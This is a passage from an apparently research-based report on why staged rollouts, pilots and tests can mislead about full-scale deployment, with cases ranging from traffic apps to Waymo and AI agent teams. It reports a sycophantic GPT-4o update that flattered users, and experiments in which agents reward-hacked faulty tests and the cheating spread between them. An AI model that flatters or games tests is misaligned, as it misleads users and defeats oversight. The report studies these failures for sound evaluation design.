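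### Extrapolating from the stages of a rollout

A staged rollout provides averages at several shares, which is more information than a single pilot gives. In the town, the average trip takes

*f*(15 + 40*f*) + (1 − *f*)(40 − 20*f*) = 40 − 45*f* + 60*f*² minutes.

At 0%, 10% and 20%, that is 40, 36.1 and 33.4 minutes. The average is still falling, but the second step saves 2.7 minutes where the first saved 3.9. If the developer knows that the curve is quadratic, these three points determine it completely, and the standard formula for extending a polynomial (Lagrange interpolation) gives

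average at 100% = 36 × 40 − 80 × 36.1 + 45 × 33.4 = 55 minutes.

A rollout that never went beyond 20% of drivers could still show that full deployment would make things worse, even if results improved at every stage.

The large weights multiply measurement error. If the three averages have independent errors of equal size, the forecast's error is √(36² + 80² + 45²), or about 99, times as large. Measuring each average to within a standard error of six seconds would leave a standard error of 9.9 minutes in the forecast, too much to distinguish 55 minutes from 40. If individual trips have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, reducing the forecast's standard error to one minute requires nearly a million independent trips at each stage. These figures assume identical traffic at every stage. If the stages happen on different days, and average traffic varies by half a minute from day to day, the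 forecast will typically be off by about 49 minutes, however many trips the developer records.

The developer also has to know the shape of the curve. A straight line through the averages at 0% and 20% predicts a seven-minute trip at full deployment. If the curve might be cubic, the developer needs a fourth measurement. With four evenly spaced stages up to 20%, the error multiplier rises from 99 to about 1,800. If the side road flows freely until 30% of drivers use it and then jams, measurements from the first three stages won't show the jam.

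*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) gives the general version of this method. It assumes that each person's outcome depends on interactions among at most β treated people at a time. The population's expected average outcome is then a polynomial of degree β in the share of people treated, regardless of who is connected to whom. With β + 1 measurements, including one before the rollout, the developer can get an unbiased estimate of the total effect without knowing who influences whom. Earlier methods needed at least a rough map of those influences.

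With evenly spaced stages up to a share *p*, the variance grows as (β/*p*)^(2β). For β = 2 and *p* = 20%, this factor is 10,000, so the standard error is multiplied by 100, close to the 99 in the town. One example in the paper is a social feature that people use in groups of up to five, so β = 5. Under the formula, stopping that rollout at 20% would multiply the standard error by nearly 10 million.

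The developer doesn't know the true value of β. Cortez and colleagues recommend choosing a low value when in doubt, because high-degree curves swing wildly outside the range of the data. That advice is sensible for ordinary estimation but risky for a safety decision, because a low β generally rules out thresholds and saturation. In the town, following it means drawing the straight line and predicting seven minutes.

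Developers can also use the stages just to detect interference, without estimating its effect at full deployment. Han and colleagues developed statistical tests for this in 2022. In the town, the saving for drivers on the side road falls from 24.4 minutes at a 1% share to 13 minutes at 20%. Without interference, it would stay the same unless something else changed between stages. A developer who sees such a drop has good reason not to rely on the pilot's contrast, even if the data are too noisy to predict the outcome at 100% from.

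Many rollouts go region by region, in an order that is not random. Early regions may differ from late ones, and the effect may change over calendar time. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) discusses both problems for health programmes. Interference is a third problem, because a region that hasn't joined is a poor control if its neighbours have. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) separates the effect of a region's own adoption from that of its neighbours, and applies the method to the rollout of Community Health Centers. The method has to assume that spillovers measured in regions that never joined would have been the same in regions that did.

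### Full deployment in part of the system

The developer doesn't need to extrapolate if part of the system can get the treatment at full strength. With cluster randomization, the developer picks whole towns at random, sends every driver in those towns to the side road and leaves the other towns alone. Drivers average 55 minutes in the chosen towns and 40 in the others, so the total effect is an extra 15 minutes.

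This works if drivers affect others only in their own town, an assumption called partial interference. Hudgens and Halloran's 2008 paper *Toward causal inference with interference* is one of the main works that rely on it. Social networks and markets rarely divide into such separate groups. Ugander and colleagues (2013) and Eckles and colleagues (2017) therefore designed experiments with clusters chosen to have few connections between them.

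In online markets, the design of a test can make a discount look more effective than it is. Suppose half the listings offer a discount, and each gains one booking a month from a full-price listing. If every listing had 10 bookings a month before, the discounted listings now have 11 and the others have 9, an apparent gain of two bookings per listing. But the total hasn't changed, and if every listing offered the discount, none would gain bookings.

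Holtz, Lobel and Liskovich (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this kind of error at Airbnb by running an individually randomized fee experiment alongside a cluster-randomized one. They attribute 32.6% of the individually randomized estimate to interference and treat that figure as a lower bound on the bias. The error can also change the decision. *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility* (2025) reports two field experiments, and in one of them correcting for interference reversed the sign of the estimated effect on the main metric.

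Clustering reduces precision because people in the same town tend to have similar outcomes. With *m* people in each cluster and a correlation *ρ* between them, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be with the same number of independent people. If 100 towns have 1,000 drivers each and *ρ* is 0.05, the 100,000 drivers provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

In a randomized saturation design, the developer randomly assigns each town a share, then randomly picks that share of its drivers to get the app. If the shares are 0%, 25%, 50% and 100%, the average trips are 40, 32.5, 32.5 and 55 minutes. The developer learns that the app shortens trips at moderate use and lengthens them at full use, without having to assume how trip time varies with use. The design also measures spillovers on untreated drivers. In the 50% towns, untreated drivers on the main road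 take 30 minutes instead of 40. An all-or-nothing cluster experiment can't show this because it has no untreated drivers in treated towns. But using four shares leaves fewer towns at each, and the towns at 100% still suffer the full harm.

If the developer may expose only 20% of all drivers, it can concentrate them in some of the towns. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2024) describes a design that first chooses some clusters and then runs a staged rollout inside them. The developer could choose 40% of the towns and raise the share of drivers exposed there from 0% to 25% and then to 50%. Extrapolating from those stages uses weights of 3, −8 and 6, which multiply error by about 10 instead of 99. Each average covers fewer drivers, so its error is about 1.6 times as large, but the forecast is still much more precise.

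The estimate becomes biased if people in the chosen clusters interact with people outside them. Choosing clusters with few outside connections reduces this bias, but Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues found that such clusters tend to contain people who resemble one another, so a random selection of them may represent the population badly.

When a system can't be divided, the developer can divide time instead. A switchback experiment assigns the entire system to the old or the new version over successive blocks of time. The town could send everyone to the side road in some hours, chosen at random, and nobody in the others. However, a jam from one hour can carry over into the next. If the first 15 minutes of each hour still reflect the previous hour's setting, the measured effect will be 11.25 minutes instead of 15. The developer can correct this by dropping those minutes from the analysis, if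 they know how long the carryover lasts.

Longer blocks reduce carryover, but they leave fewer switches, which makes the comparison less balanced. According to *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026), Bojinov and colleagues derived in 2023 the schedule that does best in the worst case if carryover ends after a known time. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) offers tests of how long carryover lasts. These tests can establish that it lasts at least a certain time, but failing to detect longer carryover does not rule it out. The paper also considers anticipation, where people react to a change before it happens.

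Switching several regions separately gives more comparisons. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) improves such designs by rebalancing the regions in every period, but it assumes that the regions don't affect one another and that carryover ends after a fixed number of periods.

None of these designs can measure slow reactions to the whole system. A switchback that alternates by the hour can't show what happens when people choose where to live based on the new travel times, and a cluster experiment in ten towns can't show how a national industry would respond.

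### When a model changes the data it predicts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known mathematical account of such reactions. In one of its examples, a bank's model predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default, so the bank charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the settings of a model. The distribution map *D* takes each θ to the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those settings. In causal terms, *D*(θ) is the result of an intervention on the model itself, written do(θ). A model's performative risk, PR(θ), is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which *D*(θ) is the same for every θ.

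A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

W(*D*(θ), *D*(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two models' settings. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. A low ε means that similar models produce similar data.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from optimal ones. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data wouldn't change it. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own use produces.

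They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads when the model predicts 50%, and each 10-point increase in the prediction raises the true chance by 2 points. A model that predicts 70% raises the chance to 74%. Retraining moves the prediction to 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 75%, and the model is stable there because its prediction matches the true chance.

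The optimal model predicts 83.3%, and the coin lands heads 76.7% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as opposed to learning. This is a concern for a gate, because a developer who rewards low error after deployment also rewards changing the world to fit the forecasts.

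Whether retraining converges depends on ε and the loss function. Let γ be the loss function's minimum curvature, and β the fastest rate at which its slope changes with the data or the settings (unrelated to the β in the rollout formula). When the model moves, the data shifts by at most ε times the distance moved. This changes the slope of the average loss by at most β times the shift in the data. Because the curvature is at least γ, the lowest point of the average loss then moves by at most 1/γ times the change in slope. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, that factor is less than 1, and retraining converges on a single stable model.

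Above that limit, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose the town's app uses yesterday's times to send everyone to the faster road. On the first day the main road takes 40 minutes and the empty side road 15, so the next day the app sends everyone to the side road. That road then takes 55 minutes and the empty main road 20, so the day after, the app sends everyone back. It alternates between the roads forever, and its forecast is wrong every day.

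Even if retraining converges, the resulting model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that, if the loss changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the data, a stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of an optimal one. This is reassuring only if ε is small. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. A developer can check for stability by retraining on current data. Checking for optimality is much harder, because current data generally don't show how other models would perform if deployed.

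### How far risk can move after a pilot

The same framework limits how much worse a model can perform after deployment than before it. Call the old model θ₀ and the new one θ, and let R(θ, *D*) be the new model's average loss on data from *D*. Then

PR(θ) = R(θ, *D*(θ₀)) + [R(θ, *D*(θ)) − R(θ, *D*(θ₀))].

The developer can measure the first term while the old model is still in charge, for example in shadow operation. The bracket is the change that deployment causes. To bound it, match each case in the old data with a case in the new data, so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. By definition, that average is W. The loss within each pair differs by at most *L* times the distance, so the bracket is at most *L* × W in size. Sensitivity limits W, which gives

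|PR(θ) − R(θ, *D*(θ₀))| ≤ *L* × ε × ‖θ − θ₀‖.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses this bound to estimate the risk of models that haven't been deployed. The estimates are tighter for small changes, since a new model close to the old one can't change the data much.

The bound is useful only if ε is estimated accurately. Suppose a gate's measured loss is 0.02, the developer will accept up to 0.05, and the units are chosen so that *L* and the distance between the models are both 1. The loss after deployment is then at most 0.021 if ε is 0.001, but if ε is 0.1 it could be as high as 0.12, which is over the developer's limit. A hundredfold difference is plausible because ε depends on scale. For a traffic app, Jagadeesan and colleagues describe ε as proportional to the number of users, so an estimate from a 1% pilot would have to be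 multiplied by 100 for full deployment.

The developer also cannot learn ε from existing records, because ε describes how the world reacts when the model changes, and data collected under one model contain no such change. After deploying a second model, the developer can divide the distance the data moved by the distance between the two models. But ε must be at least as large as this ratio for every possible pair of models, so each measurement gives only a lower bound on ε.

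A more thorough approach is to deploy enough versions that every other version is close to one of them. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that if no version is further than *r* from a deployed one, the developer can estimate the risk of any version to within *r* × *L* × ε. But the number of deployments can be very large. Trying ten values for each of five settings means 100,000 versions. Their algorithm avoids many of these deployments by using data from one to rule out other versions that must be worse, but it needs ε as an input. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) presents algorithms that don't need ε as an input. They still learn by deploying models, and their guarantees still depend on how sensitive the data really are.

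A good enough simulation would avoid all this. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that someone who can simulate how the environment responds could train a nearly optimal model without interacting with the real world. But such a simulation is itself a world model, one that predicts people's reactions to another world model, and it needs separate evidence that its predictions are accurate.

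### Accurate predictions and harmful decisions

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because publishing a forecast changes the economy. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered him by proving that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published. In the town, that forecast is 31.7 minutes for both roads. If about 42% of drivers then choose the side road, both times are right and nobody gains by switching.

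*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find accurate predictions efficiently, even if outcomes jump abruptly in response to them. The method makes predictions one after another, adjusts to the observed outcomes, then picks one of the resulting versions at random. Its predictions are calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The method assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not people's recorded characteristics. It also needs real reactions to real predictions, so a developer can't complete it before deployment.

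Perdomo also shows that such predictions can be useless. In his example, an event's true chance is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the prediction, except that a prediction of exactly 50% leads to a chance of 51%. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number slightly above it will be almost perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error will be about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.01.

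If the event is an accident, accuracy is an even worse guide than this comparison suggests. A forecast of 100% makes the accident happen 99% of the time, so its error is also 0.01. It ties with the other most accurate forecast, although it leads to 99 times as many accidents.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two realistic medical examples of this problem. A model's prediction that a patient will be readmitted to hospital may prove wrong because it prompts extra care. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look right.

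van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this second pattern occurs. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer and decides to keep it for those with the best predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so these patients lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped.

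Suppose there are 1,000 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy doubles six-month survival for those with fast-growing tumours but does nothing for the others. The table includes the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. It is the chance that the model gives a random survivor a better forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | AUC |
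|---|---|---|---|
| Before, when everyone gets radiotherapy | 400 | 700 | 0.65 |
| After, when only slow-growing tumours get it | 200 | 700 | 0.75 |

The new policy causes 200 more deaths within six months, and the model's score improves. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the deployment had gone well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated treatments that help on average and found that harmful models of this kind also occur outside extreme cases, and that the AUC sometimes rises by more than 0.1.

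A falling score can be equally misleading. Suppose a model identifies 1,000 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 1,000 with a 10% risk, and doctors start giving the first group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 150 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer, at 15% and 10%. A hospital might withdraw the model for poor performance.

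A loss of calibration after deployment shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is good. The radiotherapy model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. The heart model still predicts a 30% risk of heart attack, but only 15% of the patients given that prediction now have one. Both models have become miscalibrated, although using the first harmed patients and using the second helped them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that stays calibrated after its introduction has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

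Retraining can remove even this warning. A radiotherapy model retrained on the new data will predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is now correct, and the hospital will keep withholding treatment from patients who have them. The model is calibrated and stable, and the new records contain no sign that 200 more people could have survived. The same could happen with a gate that blocks updates to an old server because it predicts that they will cause failures. The longer the server goes without updates, the more likely an update is to cause one.

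These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and an old policy that treated either everyone or no one. In that case, the change in AUC can show whether a model helped, but only to someone who knows the old policy. The rise from 0.65 to 0.75 is a bad sign because the hospital used to treat everyone. A rise would have been a good sign if the hospital had treated no one and then started treating patients with good predicted survival.

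Finding out whether a model improves decisions requires comparing people's outcomes with and without it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, point out that the original performative framework doesn't define this comparison, because some model is always in use. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is a start, but other things may have changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a cluster randomized trial in which some doctors get the model and others don't. The trial has to begin before every doctor has the model. If doctors with and without it compete for the same beds or machines, each group's decisions will also affect the other group's patients.

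## What happened when tested systems were scaled up

The two roads and the radiotherapy model are invented examples. Results at scale have also differed from earlier tests in real cases, a few of which are documented well enough to suggest why.

These cases can't show how often tests mislead, because failures at scale get more attention than successes. Suppose 1,000 tested systems go into full use and 10 of them fail. If researchers and journalists write up half the failures but only 1 in 200 of the successes, the published record will contain about five of each, although the true failure rate is 1%. Developers can still use the cases to learn which mechanisms to look for in other systems.

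### Jobs, cash and teachers

In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested a programme that helped young, educated job seekers in France find work. They used a randomized saturation design to measure its effect on people outside the programme. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of job seekers who would get help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

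Eight months later, the unemployed people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely than the rest to have stable jobs, which would have counted as a success in an ordinary trial. But Crépon and colleagues found that the programme had very little net benefit. The gains were temporary and seemed to come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no help. This displacement was strongest in weak labour markets and where educated workers competed mainly with one another.

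Scarce vacancies would explain the displacement, because a job that goes to one applicant is then lost to another. A pilot in a town with plenty of vacancies would therefore be poor evidence about a national programme during a recession, even if it measured displacement correctly.

Effects on outsiders can also be positive. In 2022, Dennis Egger and colleagues reported on an experiment that gave large one-off cash grants to poor households in rural Kenya. Recipients spent more at local businesses, and neighbouring households that received nothing also ended up better off. A trial that used those neighbours as its control group would have underestimated the total benefit. Much of the contrast with the French programme is probably because grants bring new money into the local economy, while help with job applications creates few new vacancies.

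A trial can also mislead if a different organization runs the full programme. Trials in several developing countries had found that pupils learn more when schools hire extra teachers on fixed-term contracts, which are cheaper than civil service posts and can end if the teacher performs badly. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced such a programme. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, studied its pilot in 192 schools. They randomly assigned 64 schools to get a contract teacher through the government, 64 through the charity World Vision, and 64 to get none.

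World Vision's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations. The government's teachers, on identical contracts, had a significantly smaller effect, indistinguishable from zero. Differences in the teachers' recorded characteristics explained little of the gap.

Politics may explain more of it. The pilot began in June 2010. That October, a year before it ended, the ministry gave in to outside political pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, nearly one for every school. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Fixed-term contracts motivate teachers to work harder only if they believe keeping the job depends on their effort, and the union's campaign seems to have weakened that belief. Bold and colleagues could detect this effect only among the teachers the government had hired for the pilot. Those teachers also waited longer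 for their salaries, and longer delays were associated with smaller improvements in test scores.

Bold's team call this explanation more tentative than the main result, which is sensible because nobody randomized the union's campaign. But the trial shows that national expansion didn't cancel the benefit everywhere, since World Vision's teachers raised scores during the expansion.

The national programme also left out the features that had worked best. The largest gains, about 0.4 standard deviations, came in schools that paid the higher salary and trained a committee that included parents to oversee the teacher. Only 16 schools had that combination, so the figure is uncertain. The ministry gave its 18,000 teachers non-renewable two-year contracts, so the prospect of renewal could not motivate them.

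A gate could run into the same problem. If the engineers who designed it also run the pilot, they may review doubtful cases quickly and keep the settings they tested. A customer's staff might take days to review a case, or loosen the settings after the first complaint. The pilot would then be weaker evidence of how the gate performs when anyone other than its designers runs it.

### An update that users liked

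In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-release tests. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy. The company decided to release the update because users had responded positively.

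The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented this. Unlike the rare harms that small pilots usually miss, flattery was common enough for the pilot's users to encounter it, and they apparently enjoyed it. OpenAI judged its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also used ratings of this kind to reward the model during training, so it had trained the model partly to do well on a measure it then used to test it. More users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update, but not of whether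 it was good for them.

This is much like the exploitability gap, with users' immediate reactions in place of a world model's predictions. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If someone enjoys hearing that a rash decision is brave but regrets the decision a month later, a short pilot will record only the enjoyment.

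The update also combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An approval process that tested the changes one at a time could have approved them all and still allowed the harmful combination.

Full deployment seems to have exposed this fault rather than created it. The update could have caused the same problems for any user in the A/B tests, but OpenAI was not measuring those problems.

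### Waymo's cars in a blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December 2025, a much larger power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco.

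In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above usual, and remote workers took longer to answer. Some cars stood waiting at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

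Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stop the car could not end without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the trouble at dark signals.

Other evidence suggests that the disruption was serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance was 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges that its records can't fully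 separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, and it thinks they leave out many incidents.

The likely reason is that all the cars relied on the same remote workers. Suppose the workers can answer 10 requests a minute. The queue stays short if the cars send 6 a minute, but if the fleet doubles and they send 12, the backlog grows by 2 every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 12 minutes. A test with half as many cars in the same blackout would have shown no problem.

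Cars normally send requests for help at different times, but a blackout makes hundreds of them do so at once. Stationary cars also slow the traffic around them, which can lead to more requests. According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

That diagnosis is a warning for anyone using a world model to approve actions, because a natural design is to refer uncertain actions to a person. Waymo's cars handled most of the dark traffic signals successfully, and each request for help was reasonably cautious. But a record of good individual decisions doesn't show what will happen when one event makes thousands of actions uncertain at about the same time.

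Before the blackout, during an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Since the blackout, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can now also mark a region as having lost power, so that cars there ask for help less often. The second change shortens the queue by removing some human checks, so its safety depends on how well the cars judge dark signals on their own.

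Another shared cause, holiday gridlock, produced a different failure the following summer. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that idling cars ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours.

### Teams of AI agents

Developers often test one AI agent at a time and then deploy many agents that share files, budgets or calendars. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what can change between the two in four simulated settings. It compared one coordinator agent that acted for every user with a team of agents that each acted for one user and could message each other. The table gives average results for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

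| Setting and score | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging software changes, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic, urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

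In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks within each model's abilities, so the gaps mostly reflect poor coordination rather than a lack of skill.

Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Team size may not fully explain the drop, because different team sizes faced different scenarios. Still, a developer who had tested only teams of four would have had little reason to expect most agents in a team of sixteen to do nothing.

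Sending messages wasn't enough to solve these problems. In the meals and trips setting, 94–99% of the teams that completed an order or booking had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But that agent had the message in its context (the text the model works from) in only 47–67% of cases when it committed to the order. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and required agents to read their messages before committing, 73% of the Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's. The failures were fixable, but each setting needed a different fix, and a developer would first have to test a whole team to discover the problem.

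Agents can also learn bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one automated test was wrong and could be passed only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. The agents were instructed not to cheat and to report tasks they could not complete.

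Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

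The comparison between 44% and 2% was not fully randomized, because after the first round the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour. But Vaid also ran experiments that varied the contents of the record, and these support the same conclusion. With no accepted cheat in the record, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6-terra agents cheated. With one accepted cheat, the shares were 86% and 58%, respectively.

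Team size had little effect by itself. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. In one experiment, a third of agents in teams cheated before seeing any teammate's work, but Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

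A gate could easily produce this form of performativity. If agents can see which proposals the gate has approved, many later proposals can copy one that was wrongly approved. A pilot with isolated agents would not reveal this. Blocking bad proposals may not be enough to prevent the copying. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

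The effect varies widely with the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often it would start in real use.

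### A system that may need a full-scale test

All these systems could be tested on a small scale, even if the results were misleading. That may not be possible for stratospheric aerosols, tiny particles that could cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight. A small release can show how droplets form in clean air, but in sustained use, aircraft would be adding material to an existing cloud of particles. The particles would probably grow larger and so become less effective, and testing this requires a cloud that nobody could confine to one region.

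A small release would also be hard to detect. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by roughly 0.5 °C the following year. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes, and scientists could not distinguish their effects on the climate from ordinary variations in the weather.

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied to the claim that only full-scale use could test geoengineering. They proposed a test much like a switchback experiment on the whole planet. The amount of sunlight blocked would vary in a regular cycle, such as on for a few years and then off, and researchers would look for climate changes that follow the same cycle. Ordinary variations don't keep to that schedule, so they tend to average out.

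One study used a climate model to estimate what a ten-year geoengineering test could show at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. The test could establish with 90% confidence that the temperature response was no more than 1.5 °C above its estimated value. This limit is loose, since doubling carbon dioxide warms the same model by 2.2 °C over about 70 years, but it could rule out some of the worst surprises. Estimating the response to within 25% would take several decades, even with a test at more than a quarter of full strength.

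Rainfall is harder to predict from a short test. In the simulations, Indian rainfall changed about six times as much per degree of temperature change in a two-year cycle as in a 64-year one. A short test could therefore greatly overstate how much sustained use would change the monsoon for a given amount of cooling. Slow processes, such as changes in ocean circulation, would not show up at all.

The reply is convincing on its main point, that a limited test could measure some of the climate's faster responses. But its estimates of what a test could reveal come from a climate model, the kind of model the test would be checking. The simulations also dim the sun directly, so they don't show whether the particles would grow, which MacMynowski and colleagues treat as a separate question. They also accept that a test large enough to detect worldwide could fairly be called "sub-scale deployment".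 People who depend on the monsoon would be exposed to its effects before anyone knew how large those effects were.

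## Limiting permission to what the tests support

Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts, and Kenya's contract teachers had raised test scores when a charity hired them. Both findings were sound, but people relied on them in conditions that the tests hadn't covered. A gate can reduce this risk by limiting each permission to what the evidence supports, which may mean approving an action for 1% of users but not for all of them. The developer then needs a rule for deciding from the test results whether to approve an action.

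### Setting a threshold from test results

*CORA* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate mobile phones. The guardrail gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1 and permits the action if the score is no higher than a threshold. The developer sets the threshold to limit executed harm, which is the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and permitted.

The usual way to do this, conformal risk control, uses *n* test actions whose results are known. If the gate would have let through *k* harmful ones at a given threshold, that threshold is acceptable when (k + 1)/(n + 1) is within the limit. With a 1% limit and 999 test actions, the gate may let through at most nine harmful ones. With 20 test actions, the result is 1/21, or 4.8%, even if the gate lets through no harmful ones, so it has to refuse everything.

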